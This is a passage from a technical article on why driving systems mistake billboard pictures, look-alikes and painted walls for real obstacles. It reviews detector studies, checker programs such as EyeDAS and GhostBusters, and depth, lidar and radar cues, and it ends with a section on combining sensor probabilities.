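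The same rule also hides the error in tests. On CityPersons, a detection that matches an ignored region doesn't count as a mistake. A detector that reported every person on every poster would get the same result as one that reported none, if they did equally well on real people. A calibration test that follows this rule would leave out the posters too, so its reliability diagram couldn't show that the detector's scores for them were too high.

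Labelling pictures of trucks as background would fix the test, but it would fix the detector only if the network can distinguish the pictures from real trucks. Suppose it can't distinguish between 1,000 patches, of which 950 show real trucks and 50 show pictures labelled "background". The loss is lowest when every patch has a truck score of 0.95, so the pictures still score high. If the network's features include the frame around the picture, training can separate the two groups.

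### Posters that survive a high threshold

*The EuroCity Persons Dataset* gives some of the most direct evidence on how confidently detectors accept pictures. Its images have separate labels for depictions and reflections, so the researchers could count how often a detector mistook either for a pedestrian. They treated these detections as errors, arguing that this was right for the intended use.

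One paper examines the false alarms of Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, at many confidence thresholds. At a low threshold, the detector produced about 6 false alarms per image, and more than half came from boxes that touched a real person but fitted badly or duplicated another box. At a high threshold, it produced about 4 false alarms per 1,000 images, and such boxes accounted for around 40 percent of them. The share from depictions and reflections grew as the threshold rose, and the paper lists these among the hardest errors to remove.

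Raising the threshold can remove errors of any kind but cannot add them, so the number of posters reported as people must have fallen or stayed the same. Other errors fell faster because most come from blurred or partial images, which the detector scores low, whereas a poster of a person can be as sharp as a real pedestrian. A manufacturer that raises the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 to reduce false braking would probably eliminate many false detections of shadows and oddly shaped bushes, but far fewer of advertisements.

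The figures concern people rather than trucks, they combine printed pictures with reflections in shop windows, and the detector is from 2018. Better recognition alone would probably not change the pattern, though, because a detector that recognises people more reliably will also recognise them more reliably on posters.

### EyeDAS, a checker for flat objects

In *EyeDAS*, Levy, Nassi and colleagues (2022) tried to solve the problem with a separate program that checks each object after the detector finds it. They took 2,000 objects (people, animals and vehicles) from seven YouTube dashcam videos filmed in New York, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Miami, London, Dubai and George Town. About 95 percent were real, and the rest were pictures on billboards.

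The researchers first ran seven detectors that were common at the time. The paper gives only percentages for the pictures, but these all fit a test set of 42:

| Detector | Pictures accepted as real | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 | 42 | 100% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 41 | 98% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 39 | 93% |
| SSD, Inception v2 | 37 | 88% |
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53, 608-pixel input | 33 | 79% |
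| SSD, MobileNet v2 | 33 | 79% |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet v2 | 30 | 71% |

These shares are probably too high for billboards in general. Levy and colleagues used a YOLOv3 detector to find the objects in the videos, so the test left out any picture that this detector missed. That probably also explains the 100 percent in the first row. But the table does show that a picture that fools one detector will usually fool others, so a second camera network would add little protection.

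EyeDAS itself compares successive images of the same object. It cuts out the object with a little of its surroundings, waits 200 milliseconds and cuts it out again. As the car moves, the background shifts behind a real object, but the area around a pictured object is mostly more billboard, which moves along with it. Four measures look for such changes:

- how the pattern of blur changes, partly because the camera's autofocus treats near and far things differently
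- how the overall sharpness changes
- how the balance between the two main colours changes
- how the edges in the image change

A small classifier then combines the four results into one decision. Levy and colleagues trained it on 150 real objects and 70 pictures, including rotated copies of some pictures. Processing takes about 20 milliseconds, so the decision comes roughly 220 milliseconds after the detection. A car at the L9's speed of 77 km/h would travel 4.7 metres in that time.

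At its ordinary threshold, EyeDAS rejected all 42 pictures but also 3.2 percent of the real objects, about 56 of the roughly 1,740 in the test. Levy and colleagues considered this unacceptable because almost every object EyeDAS checks on the road will be real. They therefore also reported the result at a threshold that accepted every real object, where EyeDAS also accepted one of the 42 pictures (2.4 percent).

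One error in 42 is consistent with a true error rate from almost zero to about 13 percent. The researchers also seem to have chosen the stricter threshold using the test objects. A manufacturer would have to set it in advance, and a real object on another road might then score below it.

For comparison, Levy and colleagues retrained three well-known image classifiers on the same 220 examples to distinguish real objects from pictures using a single frame. They also tried comparing two raw frames without the four measures.

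| Method | Real objects kept at the ordinary threshold | Pictures accepted at the ordinary threshold | Pictures accepted if every real object must be kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, one frame | 85.5% | 3 of 42 | 37 of 42 |
| VGG19, one frame | 89.3% | 6 of 42 | 38 of 42 |
| ResNet50, one frame | 76.6% | 12 of 42 | 42 of 42 |
| Two raw frames | 74.1% | 1 of 42 | 42 of 42 |
| EyeDAS, two frames | 96.8% | 0 of 42 | 1 of 42 |

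A single frame contains some information about whether an object is a picture. VGG16 rejected 39 of the 42 pictures at its ordinary threshold, but it also rejected about one real object in seven. It was nearly useless when required to keep every real object, evidently because it scored some of them as flatter than most of the pictures. Movement between frames adds a measurement that a single image lacks, although the raw-frame result shows that a second frame helps only if the program compares the right things.

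The researchers kept most of each classifier's weights fixed and had only 220 examples. A network trained on many thousands of billboards might do far better, so one frame may sometimes be enough.

The requirement to keep every real object also makes the results fragile, because the most difficult real object sets the threshold. None of the four measures was useful alone under this rule. Blur and sharpness together accepted 25 of the 42 pictures. Adding edges raised this to all 42, while adding colour instead lowered it to 5. These large swings probably come from a few objects.

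Levy and colleagues also tested EyeDAS on kinds of objects that were not in its training data. After training only on people, it accepted about 25 percent of the pictured vehicles and animals when set to accept every real one. Their claim that the method is independent of the type of object is therefore too strong. EyeDAS did better in new cities, where it accepted no pictures in all but two tests, both in New York.

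The method may do poorly in weak light, at low resolution, or when neither the object nor its background appears to change. The researchers expect the car's own movement to help with the last problem. Their argument that roads for autonomous vehicles will have adequate lighting is less convincing, because expressways are often unlit at night while billboards beside them may be brightly lit.

### Real objects and look-alikes in CLIP

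Newer general-purpose networks learn from images with captions instead of images labeled from a fixed list of classes. Captions often mention that something is a toy, a drawing or a poster, so these networks have had some chance to learn how such things differ from real objects. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, turns both images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. An image and a caption that match should have similar embeddings.

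Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference*, tested a version of CLIP on about 500 images of real things and 700 images of look-alikes. The look-alikes were toys, sculptures, drawings and chance resemblances, such as a rock that looks like an animal. The images covered 16 categories, mostly animals but also cars, bikes, houses and aeroplanes.

The first test used text alone. For a picture of a car, it checked whether the picture's embedding was closer to that of "A photo of a real car" or "An image of an object that looks like a car". The best pair of phrases classified 81 percent of the images correctly, compared with about 58 percent for calling every image a look-alike. Some other phrases for look-alikes reached only about 60 percent.

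The researchers then looked for the difference in the images themselves. For each category $k$, they averaged the embeddings of the look-alikes and subtracted the average for the real objects:

$$\mathbf{d}_k = \bar{\mathbf{e}}_{\text{look-alike},k} - \bar{\mathbf{e}}_{\text{real},k}$$

The result is a direction from "real" to "look-alike". If embeddings had only two numbers, real cars might average (0.6, 0.1) and look-alike cars (0.5, 0.4), which gives the direction (−0.1, 0.3). An image that lies far along this direction is probably a look-alike. (The real embeddings have 512 numbers.)

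Cohen and colleagues judged cars using the average direction from the other 15 categories, so the method couldn't just memorise what toy cars look like. This direction alone was right for 88 percent of the images, and combining it with a phrase raised the accuracy to about 95 percent. These figures are probably slightly too high because they are the best results from several settings.

Another test used CLIP to search millions of captioned web images. When the query was "an image of" followed by an object's name, human raters judged only 24 percent of the top five results to be real examples of the object. Shifting the query away from the look-alike direction raised this to 83 percent.

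These results suggest that CLIP's features contain much of the information needed to tell an object from an imitation, but that a plain query for the object uses little of it. This agrees with what Perez-Lebel and colleagues found for paintings and toys in ordinary classifiers. If the same holds for driving detectors, a manufacturer might be able to add a check for depictions without training a network from scratch.

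A billboard is a harder case than most of these images because a sharp photograph shows nearly all the materials, proportions and textures that distinguish a real car from a toy or a drawing. An accuracy of 95 percent would also be far too low for a check that can cancel braking. If the error rate were the same for real and false objects, the check would reject 50 of every 1,000 real vehicles.

CLIP dates from 2021, and nobody seems to have published a test of the same question on the vision-language models of 2026. These models would probably recognise a billboard much more reliably when asked about the whole scene. But recognition may not be enough. GPT-4o identified a billboard with a stop sign and still classified the scene as normal.

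### Pictures, unused objects and look-alikes on the road

Press reports often group the L9's crash with other odd mistakes by driving systems. Most of the known cases come from videos posted by Tesla owners, so they show what can happen but not how often. The cases date mainly from 2020 and 2021, and Tesla has changed its software a great deal since then. They are still useful because they involve three different errors.

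Some braking incidents involve pictures of objects. In April 2021, Andy Weedman found that a Tesla Model 3 kept braking on a stretch of road with no stop sign. After several drives, he noticed a billboard that showed a stop sign and reminded drivers to stop for school buses, as Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder* describes. Futurism's *Tesla Keeps “Slamming on the Brakes” When It Sees Stop Sign* reports that in a later video the car slowed from 35 mph (56 km/h) to a complete stop in the road. Levy and colleagues cite another case, in which a Tesla braked repeatedly because of a person in an advertisement on a bus.

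In other cases the object is real but not in use. *Tesla vs. Stoplights* (2021) shows a car driving behind a truck that carries traffic lights. The car's display fills with traffic lights that seem to appear on the road. The post points out that the computer is arguably right, since there are real traffic lights ahead, although they don't control any traffic.

The remaining cases involve look-alikes. Business Insider's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* (2021) describes a car that repeatedly mistook a low, yellow moon for a yellow traffic light. Other owners reported that their cars had mistaken the sun for a red light. In 2020, a Tesla on a 40 mph road began to slow for a Burger King sign, which it displayed as a stop sign, and then carried on. Tesla fixed that error in an update. Nassi and colleagues found a similar error when the Mobileye camera read an unaltered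 50, a winning number in a lottery advertisement, as a speed limit.

| Kind of error | Examples | Is the class right? | Why the car should not react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depiction | Stop sign on a billboard, person on a bus advertisement | Yes, for what the patch shows | The object is only a picture |
| Real object out of use | Traffic lights on a truck | Yes | The object has no function there |
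| Look-alike | Moon, restaurant sign, lottery number | No | It is something else |

Only look-alikes are plain classification errors. A labeller would mark the moon as background under any sensible rule, so detecting it as a traffic light would count as a mistake in both training and calibration. Training on more examples of low moons should therefore help. A labeller would almost certainly label the traffic lights on the truck as traffic lights, so a test would count that detection as correct. Whether detecting a depicted object counts as correct depends on the dataset's rule for pictures.

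Measuring depth doesn't help equally with all of them either. It could reveal that a truck or pedestrian is only a picture, because real ones are solid, and that the moon is much too far away to be a traffic light. But the traffic lights on the truck are as solid as any others, and a real stop sign is about as flat as a printed one. In those cases the car has to use the surroundings to work out whether the object applies to it, for example by noticing that the traffic lights are moving along the road.

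Jalopnik objects that a car trained to ignore stop signs on billboards might also ignore a real one in front of a billboard. The same could happen with a real truck that, from the car's position, has a billboard behind it. If nearly all the vehicles framed by billboards in the training images are pictures, the network can learn that a frame means there is no obstacle. To prevent this, developers would need training images that show real vehicles in front of billboards as well as vehicles pictured on them.

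## How a system can tell a flat picture from a solid object

As a car drives towards an object, it can work out the object's size and distance from the way the image grows. This works even if the detector has never learned anything about billboards. In a simple camera model, the width of an object in the image is

$$w = \frac{fW}{Z}$$

Here $W$ is the object's real width, $Z$ is its distance and $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. A camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view has a focal length of about 1,663 pixels. A truck 2.5 metres wide and 50 metres away then appears 83 pixels wide, as does a 5-metre-wide picture of a truck on a billboard 100 metres away.

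A stationary truck 50 metres away and a picture of a truck on a billboard 100 metres away can look equally wide in a single image. After the car drives 25 metres towards them, its distance to the real truck has halved, so the truck's image is twice as wide. The billboard is still 75 metres away, so the picture has grown by only a third.

Software can turn this growth into a distance. If the width grows from $w_1$ to $w_2$ while the car travels a distance $d$ towards a stationary object, the object's original distance was

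$$Z_1 = \frac{d\,w_2}{w_2 - w_1}$$

This gives distances of 50 metres for the truck and 100 metres for the picture. With these distances, the first formula gives real widths of 2.5 and 5 metres, and no ordinary truck is 5 metres wide.

The car needs some time to measure the difference. At the L9's speed of 77 km/h, it travels only 0.7 metres between images taken 30 times a second, and the two widths then differ by less than a pixel. After half a second, the widths are 106 pixels for the truck and 93 for the picture. If the growth measured from the detector's boxes is off by up to two pixels, the estimated distance is 47 to 54 metres for the truck and 85 to 122 metres for the picture, so the software can still tell them apart.

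The method fails in two cases, which the last two rows of this table show:

| Object ahead | Width at first | Width after the car has driven 25 m |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped truck, 2.5 m wide, 50 m away | 83 pixels | 166 pixels |
| Picture 5 m wide, 100 m away | 83 pixels | 111 pixels |
| Picture 2.5 m wide, 50 m away | 83 pixels | 166 pixels |
| Truck 2.5 m wide, 50 m away, moving at half the car's speed | 83 pixels | 111 pixels |

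The slow truck appears the same size as the large picture at every moment, because its size, distance and closing speed are all half those of the picture. The time to collision is also the same for both, so the growth of the image still shows how urgent the situation would be if the object were solid and in the way. The car needs another measurement to tell which of the two it is.

### Height above the road

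The camera's height can provide the missing scale. On a level road, anything as high as the camera appears on the horizon, and a point on the road appears $fh/Z$ pixels below it, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $h$ is the camera's height and $Z$ is the distance to the point. For a camera 1.4 metres up, the tyres of a truck 50 metres away appear 47 pixels below the horizon, whether or not the truck is moving. If a picture of a truck is 100 metres away and its wheels are 5.5 metres above the road, the wheels appear 68 pixels above the horizon. As the car approaches, the real tyres move down in the image and the pictured wheels move up.

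A system can still detect a lower billboard by comparing two estimates of its distance. Suppose the pictured wheels are 0.7 metres above the ground and 100 metres away. They appear 12 pixels below the horizon, where the tyres of a real truck 200 metres away would be. If the system assumes the wheels are on the road, it places them at 200 metres, but the rate at which the image grows as the car approaches gives a distance of 100 metres. The disagreement suggests that the wheels are not on the road.

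The engineer who commented on the L9 crash recommended a height check of this kind, but the check depends on knowing the shape of the road. If the road climbs 5 metres over the next 100, the tyres of a real truck at the top appear 60 pixels above the horizon, so a system that rejected every truck above the horizon would eventually reject a real one. Hard braking also tips the car's nose down, and one degree of tilt shifts everything in this camera's image by 29 pixels.

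### Life-size pictures

A life-size picture of a truck looks as wide as a real truck at the same distance and grows at the same rate as the car approaches. It could also pass the height check if it stood on the ground just beyond a bend, straight ahead of the car but outside its lane.

The different distances to the parts of a solid truck can then help the system tell it from a flat picture. Suppose the car sees a truck at an angle, with the near corner 50 metres away and the far corner 58 metres away. After the car drives 25 metres towards it, details at the near corner appear twice as large in the camera image, while those at the far corner appear only 1.76 times as large. If the truck were a flat picture facing the car from 50 metres away, details at both corners would double in size. The real truck also covers and uncovers parts of the scenery behind it as the car moves, which is close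 to what EyeDAS looks for around an object.

A truck seen directly from behind shows much less depth. Its rear doors are nearly flat, and lights that stick out by 10 centimetres change the growth by about 0.2 percent, or a third of a pixel across the whole truck. A test for flatness could therefore reject the back of a real truck, the part most often visible from a following car.

Contact with the road is better evidence. A real truck has tyres that touch the asphalt and a shadow that moves with the sun, while a picture usually ends at a frame with a gap or posts underneath. These details are small at a distance, and darkness or spray can hide them.

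A map can also list permanent billboards and sign gantries. If a "truck" appears at the exact position of a listed billboard on every drive, it is probably a picture. But a real truck can stop in front of a billboard, so a match with the map only makes it more likely that the object is a picture. The map also won't include an advertisement on the back of a truck.

If a life-size picture appears in the car's lane, the car should usually brake anyway, because the surface holding the picture is itself an obstacle, even if a board may be less dangerous to hit than a truck. The exceptions are pictures painted or projected onto the road surface.

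### Depth from one camera or two

Two cameras side by side can measure relief even when the car is still. An object's position differs between the two images by $fB/Z$ pixels, where $B$ is the distance between the cameras. With the cameras 30 centimetres apart, this shift is 10 pixels at 50 metres and 5 pixels at 100 metres, so the truck and the large billboard are easy to separate. The shifts of the near and far corners of the angled truck differ by a measurable 1.4 pixels, but 10 centimetres of relief on its rear doors would make a difference of only 0.02 pixels.

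Many systems instead use a network that estimates depth from a single image. Such networks learn from many scenes which shapes usually go with which depths, so a convincing picture can mislead them in the same way as it misleads a detector. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, tested this with a stereo camera and a lidar-based depth camera. Their 617 test images came from 72 real scenes with pictures, paintings on walls or floors, and videos on screens. For comparison, they also used Booster, a dataset with many transparent and reflective objects. The table gives the share of pixels where the estimated shift was wrong by more than three pixels:

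| Method | Images it uses | Pictures, paintings and screens | Transparent areas in Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | One | 43% | 69% |
| DUSt3R | Several | 45% | 64% |
| VGGT | Several | 45% | 65% |
| RAFT-Stereo | Two, matched point by point | 13% | 59% |

A second view helped only the method that explicitly matches points between the images. Yao and colleagues found that DUSt3R and VGGT still relied heavily on a scene's appearance, even though they also receive several views. Stereo matching works on a printed truck because the print has plenty of detail to match, but it fails on glass because the two cameras capture different reflections.

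The size of the gap is less certain. Yao and colleagues describe fine-tuning models on their own illusion images, and if RAFT-Stereo was one of them, that training explains part of its advantage. Most of the scenes also seem to be much smaller than a road, and a stereo camera becomes less precise with distance.

Single-image depth networks can also mistake a flat picture for a solid object when they receive only part of the scene. For *The 3D Mirage*, Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025) collected 468 photographs of street art and other pictures that look three-dimensional, about 8 percent of them billboards or similar advertisements. In one driving scene, Depth Anything V2 correctly treated a patterned piece of road as flat when it had the whole image, but produced obstacles that did not exist when it had only a crop around the pattern. A car that uses such a network to check a detector should therefore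 give it the whole image, not just the contents of the detector's box.

### Lidar and radar returns from a truck and a sign

Lidar avoids most of these problems because it measures distance directly. A lidar that sends pulses 0.1 degrees apart horizontally and 0.2 degrees apart vertically would place about 290 points on the rear of a box truck 60 metres away, enough to show a flat, upright rectangle. A billboard of the same size would produce the same shape, so the main difference is where the rectangle is.

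| Object | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|
| Rear of a stopped truck in the lane | Upright patch that starts close to the road and hides the road behind it | Usually a strong echo in the direction of the lane |
| Panel beside the road | Upright patch outside the lane, often with posts below | Strong or weak echo, depending on the frame and the angle |
| Sign above the road | Upright patch about 5 metres up, with road visible underneath | Often a strong echo in the direction of the lane |
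| Board standing across the lane | Upright patch that reaches down to the road | Strong echo from metal, weak from wood or foam |
| Picture projected on the road | Only the road surface | No separate echo |

Lidar can therefore show whether something solid occupies the space the car is about to drive through, which is what matters for braking. It doesn't have to identify whether the object is a truck. For the overhead sign, the lidar points on the road underneath are especially useful, because the pulses could not have reached the road through a truck.

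Radar has more trouble with the sign. All stationary objects straight ahead approach at the car's own speed, so speed can't distinguish a stopped truck from a sign gantry. Height could, but many radars can't resolve the small difference in angle. From a radar half a metre above the road, the lower edge of a sign 5.5 metres up and 100 metres away is 2.9 degrees above the horizontal, while the middle of a truck's rear at the same distance is 0.9 degrees above it.

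The angle grows as the car approaches, until the sign leaves the radar's beam while the truck stays in it. If the beam reaches 5 degrees upwards, the lower edge of the sign leaves it at 57 metres. At 77 km/h, that is 2.7 seconds before the car passes underneath, which is enough time to brake but late to start braking gently.

Radars are often less sensitive to stationary objects, so a weak or missing radar track could mean either that there is nothing solid ahead or that the software has discounted a stopped truck. Treating large, high surfaces as signs is also dangerous. In the 2016 crash in Florida, for example, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a trailer crossing the road.

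### Phantom tests on a Tesla and a Mobileye camera

In an early series of experiments, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested whether the other sensors on a commercial car would keep it from reacting to a picture. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, they call a picture without depth a "phantom" if a driver-assistance system treats it as real. They tested two generations of the Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630 camera, which warns the driver but does not brake.

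In one test on a closed road, a Model X drove at 18 mph (29 km/h) towards a projected image of a pedestrian. Its display showed a person, and the car slowed to 14 mph (23 km/h). In another test, a newer Model X on Autopilot stopped for a stop sign shown for half a second in an advertisement on a television screen. The Mobileye camera issued false notifications about projected road signs. Nassi and colleagues' project page also shows a Tesla detecting a projected car as a real one, the test most similar to the billboard truck.

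The Model X had a forward radar and ultrasonic sensors, but neither could have detected a solid pedestrian because there was only a picture. Nassi and colleagues could not inspect the software, but they guess that Tesla probably followed a "better safe than sorry" policy and let the camera trigger braking on its own. Another possible reason is that people reflect radar much more weakly than cars do, so a missing echo would have been poor evidence that no pedestrian was there. Either way, the other sensors did not prevent the error, and the outcome depended on which sensor the software relied on.

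The published durations for the stop sign in the Tesla test differ. The project page gives 125 milliseconds, while the researchers' later description gives 500. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021), which summarises a Wired article about the work, gives 420 milliseconds for the Tesla and 125 for the Mobileye, so the figure on the project page may be the one for the Mobileye. At 30 images a second, even 125 milliseconds covers three or four images, so a filter that removes objects seen in only one image would not have removed the sign.

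These tests are weak evidence about the cars on sale now, because they used a few pictures in controlled conditions and Tesla has since replaced the hardware and software. They do show that a commercial car once braked for an image when no solid object was there.

### GhostBusters

To counter phantoms, the same researchers built GhostBusters, a program that checks each road sign after a detector has found it. It uses only camera images. Four small networks each examine a different aspect of the sign, and a fifth combines their internal features into one decision:

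| Network | What it receives | What can reveal a projected sign | Would this help with a printed truck? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The surroundings, with the sign masked out | A place where signs don't belong | Yes, if it learns about frames and heights |
| Surface | The sign itself, in colour | Bricks or leaves showing through | Hardly, since billboards are smooth |
| Light | The brightness of each pixel | Unusually bright light | Perhaps with a lit screen at night |
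| Depth | The movement of each part between two images | Everything shifts together | Yes, if enough of the truck's depth is visible |

The researchers split the task because a single network might rely almost entirely on brightness, which is an obvious clue for projected signs but could fail on a new surface. Like the growth calculation, the depth network relies on near things moving faster across the image than distant ones. It is less useful for flat road signs than for trucks.

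The researchers collected images of real signs by driving through city streets at night with a dashboard camera, and images of phantoms by driving past signs projected onto nine different surfaces. They used 20,432 of these images for training and 5,108 for testing. They trained the context network on another 20,658 street images with the middle masked out. The masked area had contained a sign in some of these images but not in others.

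Nassi and colleagues report a true positive rate of 0.994 at a false positive rate of zero. "Positive" here evidently means a phantom, because they justify the low false positive rate by the enormous number of real objects a car encounters. The checker therefore caught 99.4 percent of the phantoms without rejecting any real signs. If "positive" meant a real sign, it would have accepted no phantoms but rejected 0.6 percent of real signs, which would be a much worse error for a car. A single network trained on the same task caught 97.6 percent of the phantoms, so it missed four times as many.

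The researchers also measured how often phantoms fooled seven road-sign detectors. Without the checker, the phantoms succeeded between 81.2 and 99.7 percent of the time, depending on the detector, and about 90 percent on average. With the checker, the researchers report a success rate of 0.01 percent in one part of the paper and an average of less than 1 percent in another.

Less than 1 percent is a safer figure than 0.01 percent. If 0.6 percent of phantoms get past the checker and about 90 percent of those fool the detector, roughly 0.5 percent succeed. A rate of 0.01 percent is hard to measure with this test, since one image out of 5,108 is already 0.02 percent. The 0.01 percent figure might be an average over several detectors at a threshold that rejects more phantoms but also some real signs, or it might be a fraction printed as a percentage, in which case it would mean 1 percent.

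The false positive rate of zero also has limits. If about half the test images showed real signs, a checker that rejected one real sign in 850 could have passed this test without an error by luck. The researchers also chose the threshold to make the rate zero, apparently using the test images themselves. Because the training and test images came from the same drives and nine surfaces, the results may be better than they would be on a new road.

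The checker takes about 1.2 milliseconds per sign on a 2018 graphics card, so a car could easily run something similar. But a version for billboard trucks would need new training data, because projected light at night gave two of the four networks clues that a printed advertisement in daylight doesn't provide.

### Pictures and walls in Fail2Drive

Newer driving models can be tested with pictures in a simulator, where a wrong decision harms nobody. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) contains 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The two routes in a pair have the same road and traffic, but one contains something the models did not encounter in training, so a drop in the score can be attributed to that difference.

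The score combines a driving score, which falls when the car commits infractions, with the percentage of routes the car completes successfully. It is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$\text{HM} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{DS} \cdot \text{SR}}{\text{DS} + \text{SR}}$$

Here DS is the driving score and SR is the success rate. If either is zero, so is the result.

One of the 17 new scenarios puts a picture of a child or a red traffic light on an advertisement or a bus stop. The car should drive on. Unfortunately, the paper gives no separate score for these pictures. It combines them with other objects that a car should ignore, such as roadworks in another lane and people standing on the pavement. Another group of scenarios requires unfamiliar behaviour, such as stopping and waiting at a completely blocked road. The table gives each model's score on the changed routes and, in brackets, the relative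 change from the matching normal routes:

| Model | What it receives | Irrelevant objects | Unfamiliar behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 42.8 (+3.6%) | 22.1 (−30.6%) |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 66.3 (−4.7%) | 17.9 (−67.9%) |
| Orion | Six cameras | 66.0 (−8.4%) | 35.4 (−34.0%) |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 82.3 (+4.1%) | 42.6 (−46.6%) |
| SimLingo | One camera | 86.8 (−5.9%) | 31.2 (−64.2%) |
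| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 93.7 (−2.2%) | 47.2 (−43.9%) |
| PlanT 2.0 | The simulator's own object data | 82.9 (−13.7%) | 36.7 (−59.7%) |

Reactions to irrelevant objects were mostly mild. This fits the idea that a model trained to imitate driving can learn to ignore things that don't matter, but it is weak evidence about pictures because averaging could hide a strong reaction to the pictured child. PlanT 2.0 also had the largest drop, and it doesn't use camera images, so a printed child could not have fooled it the way it might fool a detector. Its mistakes included swerving around a mailbox that was not in its way.

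The most dramatic result came when a wall blocked the road. In four out of five cases, the wall showed a full-size photograph of a road. The car was supposed to stop and wait 60 seconds until the simulator removed the wall. The scores of the four strongest models (HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0) fell from around 100 to zero. In one example, SimLingo planned a path along the road in the photograph and identified a vehicle in the picture.

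The photograph can't fully explain why all four models failed. The remaining wall showed bricks, and a score of zero suggests that the models failed there too. PlanT 2.0 also failed, although its input did not include the photograph. More generally, the models had learned to drive around obstacles but not to stop and wait when there was no way through. When trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road, PlanT 2.0's score fell by 69.5 percent and that of TransFuser++ by 26.7 percent. The smaller drop for TransFuser++ suggests that the wall's appearance or shape added to the difficulty.

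TransFuser++'s failure is the most relevant to the billboard problem, because its lidar should have measured the wall easily. In a related scenario, an obstacle showed clearly in the lidar data, but the model drew no bounding box around it and drove into it. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that these models react to familiar patterns and have not learned a general concept of free and occupied space. A lidar therefore protects a car only if the software has learned to use its measurements, or if a separate rule stops the car for anything solid in its path.

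A rule-based program with access to the simulator's data scored 94.6 on the changed routes, so the tasks were solvable. Gerstenecker and colleagues don't claim the results transfer directly to real roads. CARLA's images are only partly realistic, and the tested models are research systems trained on a limited range of simulated scenes. A commercial system trained on real traffic could do much better or have different gaps.

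### Painted walls and real Teslas

In March 2025, the engineer and YouTuber Mark Rober drove a Tesla on Autopilot towards a styrofoam wall painted to look like the road ahead. Rober set the speed to 40 mph (64 km/h), according to NDTV, and the car went straight through the wall. A Lexus with a Luminar lidar system passed the tests, Futurism reported.

Critics pointed out that Rober had used basic Autopilot instead of Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving software, filmed several takes, and used a car supplied by a company that sells lidar. Some also claimed that Autopilot was off at the time. Electrek's *Tesla fans expose Tesla’s own shadiness in attempt to defend Autopilot crash* explains that it was active during the approach and switched itself off less than a second before the impact.

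Kyle Paul, a Tesla owner, repeated the test that month with Full Self-Driving. *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla's FSD With A Fake Wall* (Dnistran, 2025) reports that a Model Y with the older Hardware 3 computer failed to stop every time, and Paul had to brake. A Cybertruck with Hardware 4 showed the wall on its display early and stopped by itself in each of several runs. Notebookcheck's *Model Y HW3 vs HW4 fake wall crash test* reports a comparison between two Model Ys. The 2022 car with Hardware 3 failed all three runs, and in the last one the testers let it hit the wall. The 2024 car with Hardware 4 stopped each time.

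The older Model Y in Paul's first test did register the wall when the car was almost touching it. Carscoops notes that the car may have detected it with ultrasonic parking sensors, which would be useless at driving speed.

The repeats are good evidence that a car with only cameras can detect a painted wall. One cue it could use is how quickly objects grow in the camera image as it approaches. Between 50 and 25 metres from the wall, everything on it doubles in size, including a painted hill that appears to be a kilometre away. A real hill at that distance would grow by less than 3 percent. Tesla has not published how its newer cars recognised the wall, so they may have used this cue, the wall's edges or something else. The newer cars had sharper cameras, a faster computer and different software, and the tests can't show which of these helped them recognise the wall.

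The testers also did only a small number of runs. Even a car that fails more than half the time has a reasonable chance of stopping in three runs out of three. The testers used only a few walls on closed roads, and they published videos instead of sensor data.

The painted wall also poses the opposite danger to the billboard truck. A car may fail to brake for the wall because a picture of an empty road hides a solid obstacle, whereas it may brake needlessly for the billboard because a picture of an obstacle hangs where the road is clear. Stopping for the wall shows that a car can detect a surface behind a picture of open road. To pass the billboard test, it would also have to recognise that the surface is not in its path and keep driving, even while its detector classifies the picture as a truck.

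## How to combine two confident readings

A detector with sigmoid scores can report "truck" at 0.95 and "billboard" at 0.95 for the same patch. The scores add up to 1.9, so they can't be probabilities of mutually exclusive alternatives. Both can still be right, because a billboard that shows a truck fits both descriptions. If both are, 5 percent of such patches don't look like a truck and 5 percent don't belong to a billboard, so at least 90 percent fit both.

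Software that mistakenly treats the two scores as mutually exclusive might keep only the higher one, or rescale both to 0.5 and report high uncertainty about a scene that the two scores together describe quite well. The mutually exclusive possibilities are "solid truck" and "nothing but a picture of a truck", and neither score measures the probability of either.

### A separate variable for each question

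The repair is to store what the object looks like, whether it is solid and whether it is in the car's path as three variables, each with its own probability. Some illustrative values:

| Object | Looks like a truck | Solid | In the path, if solid | Solid and in the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck stopped in the lane | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 94% |
| Overturned truck in the lane | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 94% |
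| Truck on the hard shoulder | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Truck pictured on an overhead billboard | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 4% |

Braking should depend on the last column, which is the product of the two before it. The first variable still matters, since something that looks like a truck usually is one, but it is now only evidence about whether the object is solid.

The billboard's panel needs its own row because it is certainly solid and almost certainly not in the path. Separate rows also let the system record a real truck stopped underneath the billboard. A system with one label per patch would have to choose between the truck and the billboard.

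### From 190 trucks per picture to 4 percent

For readings that do compete, Bayes' rule gives the correct way to weigh evidence. Its odds form is the easiest to use:

$$\frac{P(\text{truck}\mid E)}{P(\text{picture}\mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{truck})}{P(\text{picture})}\times\frac{P(E\mid \text{truck})}{P(E\mid \text{picture})}$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds before the evidence $E$. The second is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the evidence is with a real truck than with a picture. Their product is the odds after the evidence, and odds of $o$ to 1 correspond to a posterior probability of $o/(o+1)$.

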